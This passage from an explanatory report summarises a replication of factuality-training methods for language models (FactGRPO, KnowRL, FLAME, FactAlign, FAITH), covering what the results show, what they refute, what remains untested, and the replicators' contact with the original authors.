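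FactGRPO's filtered precision on biographies was 1.8 points above the untrained model's, a difference that was not statistically significant. A gain of 20 points would have been obvious. The results are therefore strong evidence against large improvements from this amount of training on this model, but they do not rule out small ones.

The replication's results also do not show whether online reinforcement learning works better than preference tuning. There was no clear difference between the two, but the three online methods and two preference methods all used different rewards and data. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' comparison of DPO with precision-only GRPO is more direct evidence.

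### What the replication refutes

The strongest negative finding is about KnowRL, because its released model could be tested without retraining. The calculated rise in SimpleQA accuracy is real, but it does not mean that the model answers more questions correctly. The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness is now in doubt, although the evidence is not conclusive because the reproduction used substitute components and a different judge. The benchmark also shows that a developer can't expect these methods to work on a new model with a modest training budget, and that FAITH's training data can destroy a model's ability to write long answers.

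Nobody has reported an independent run of FactGRPO's full training, so its published gain of 23 points over six benchmarks remains untested. Nobody has reported independently retraining FactAlign with its general data either. The replication also does not show how the methods would perform on larger models, and its common benchmark does not test mathematics, coding or general helpfulness.

The team wrote to all five groups about differences between their papers and their released materials. Only the FAITH group had replied by the time the replication appeared. They supplied the missing training data for the retrieval step and confirmed that they had lost its configuration for Llama-3.
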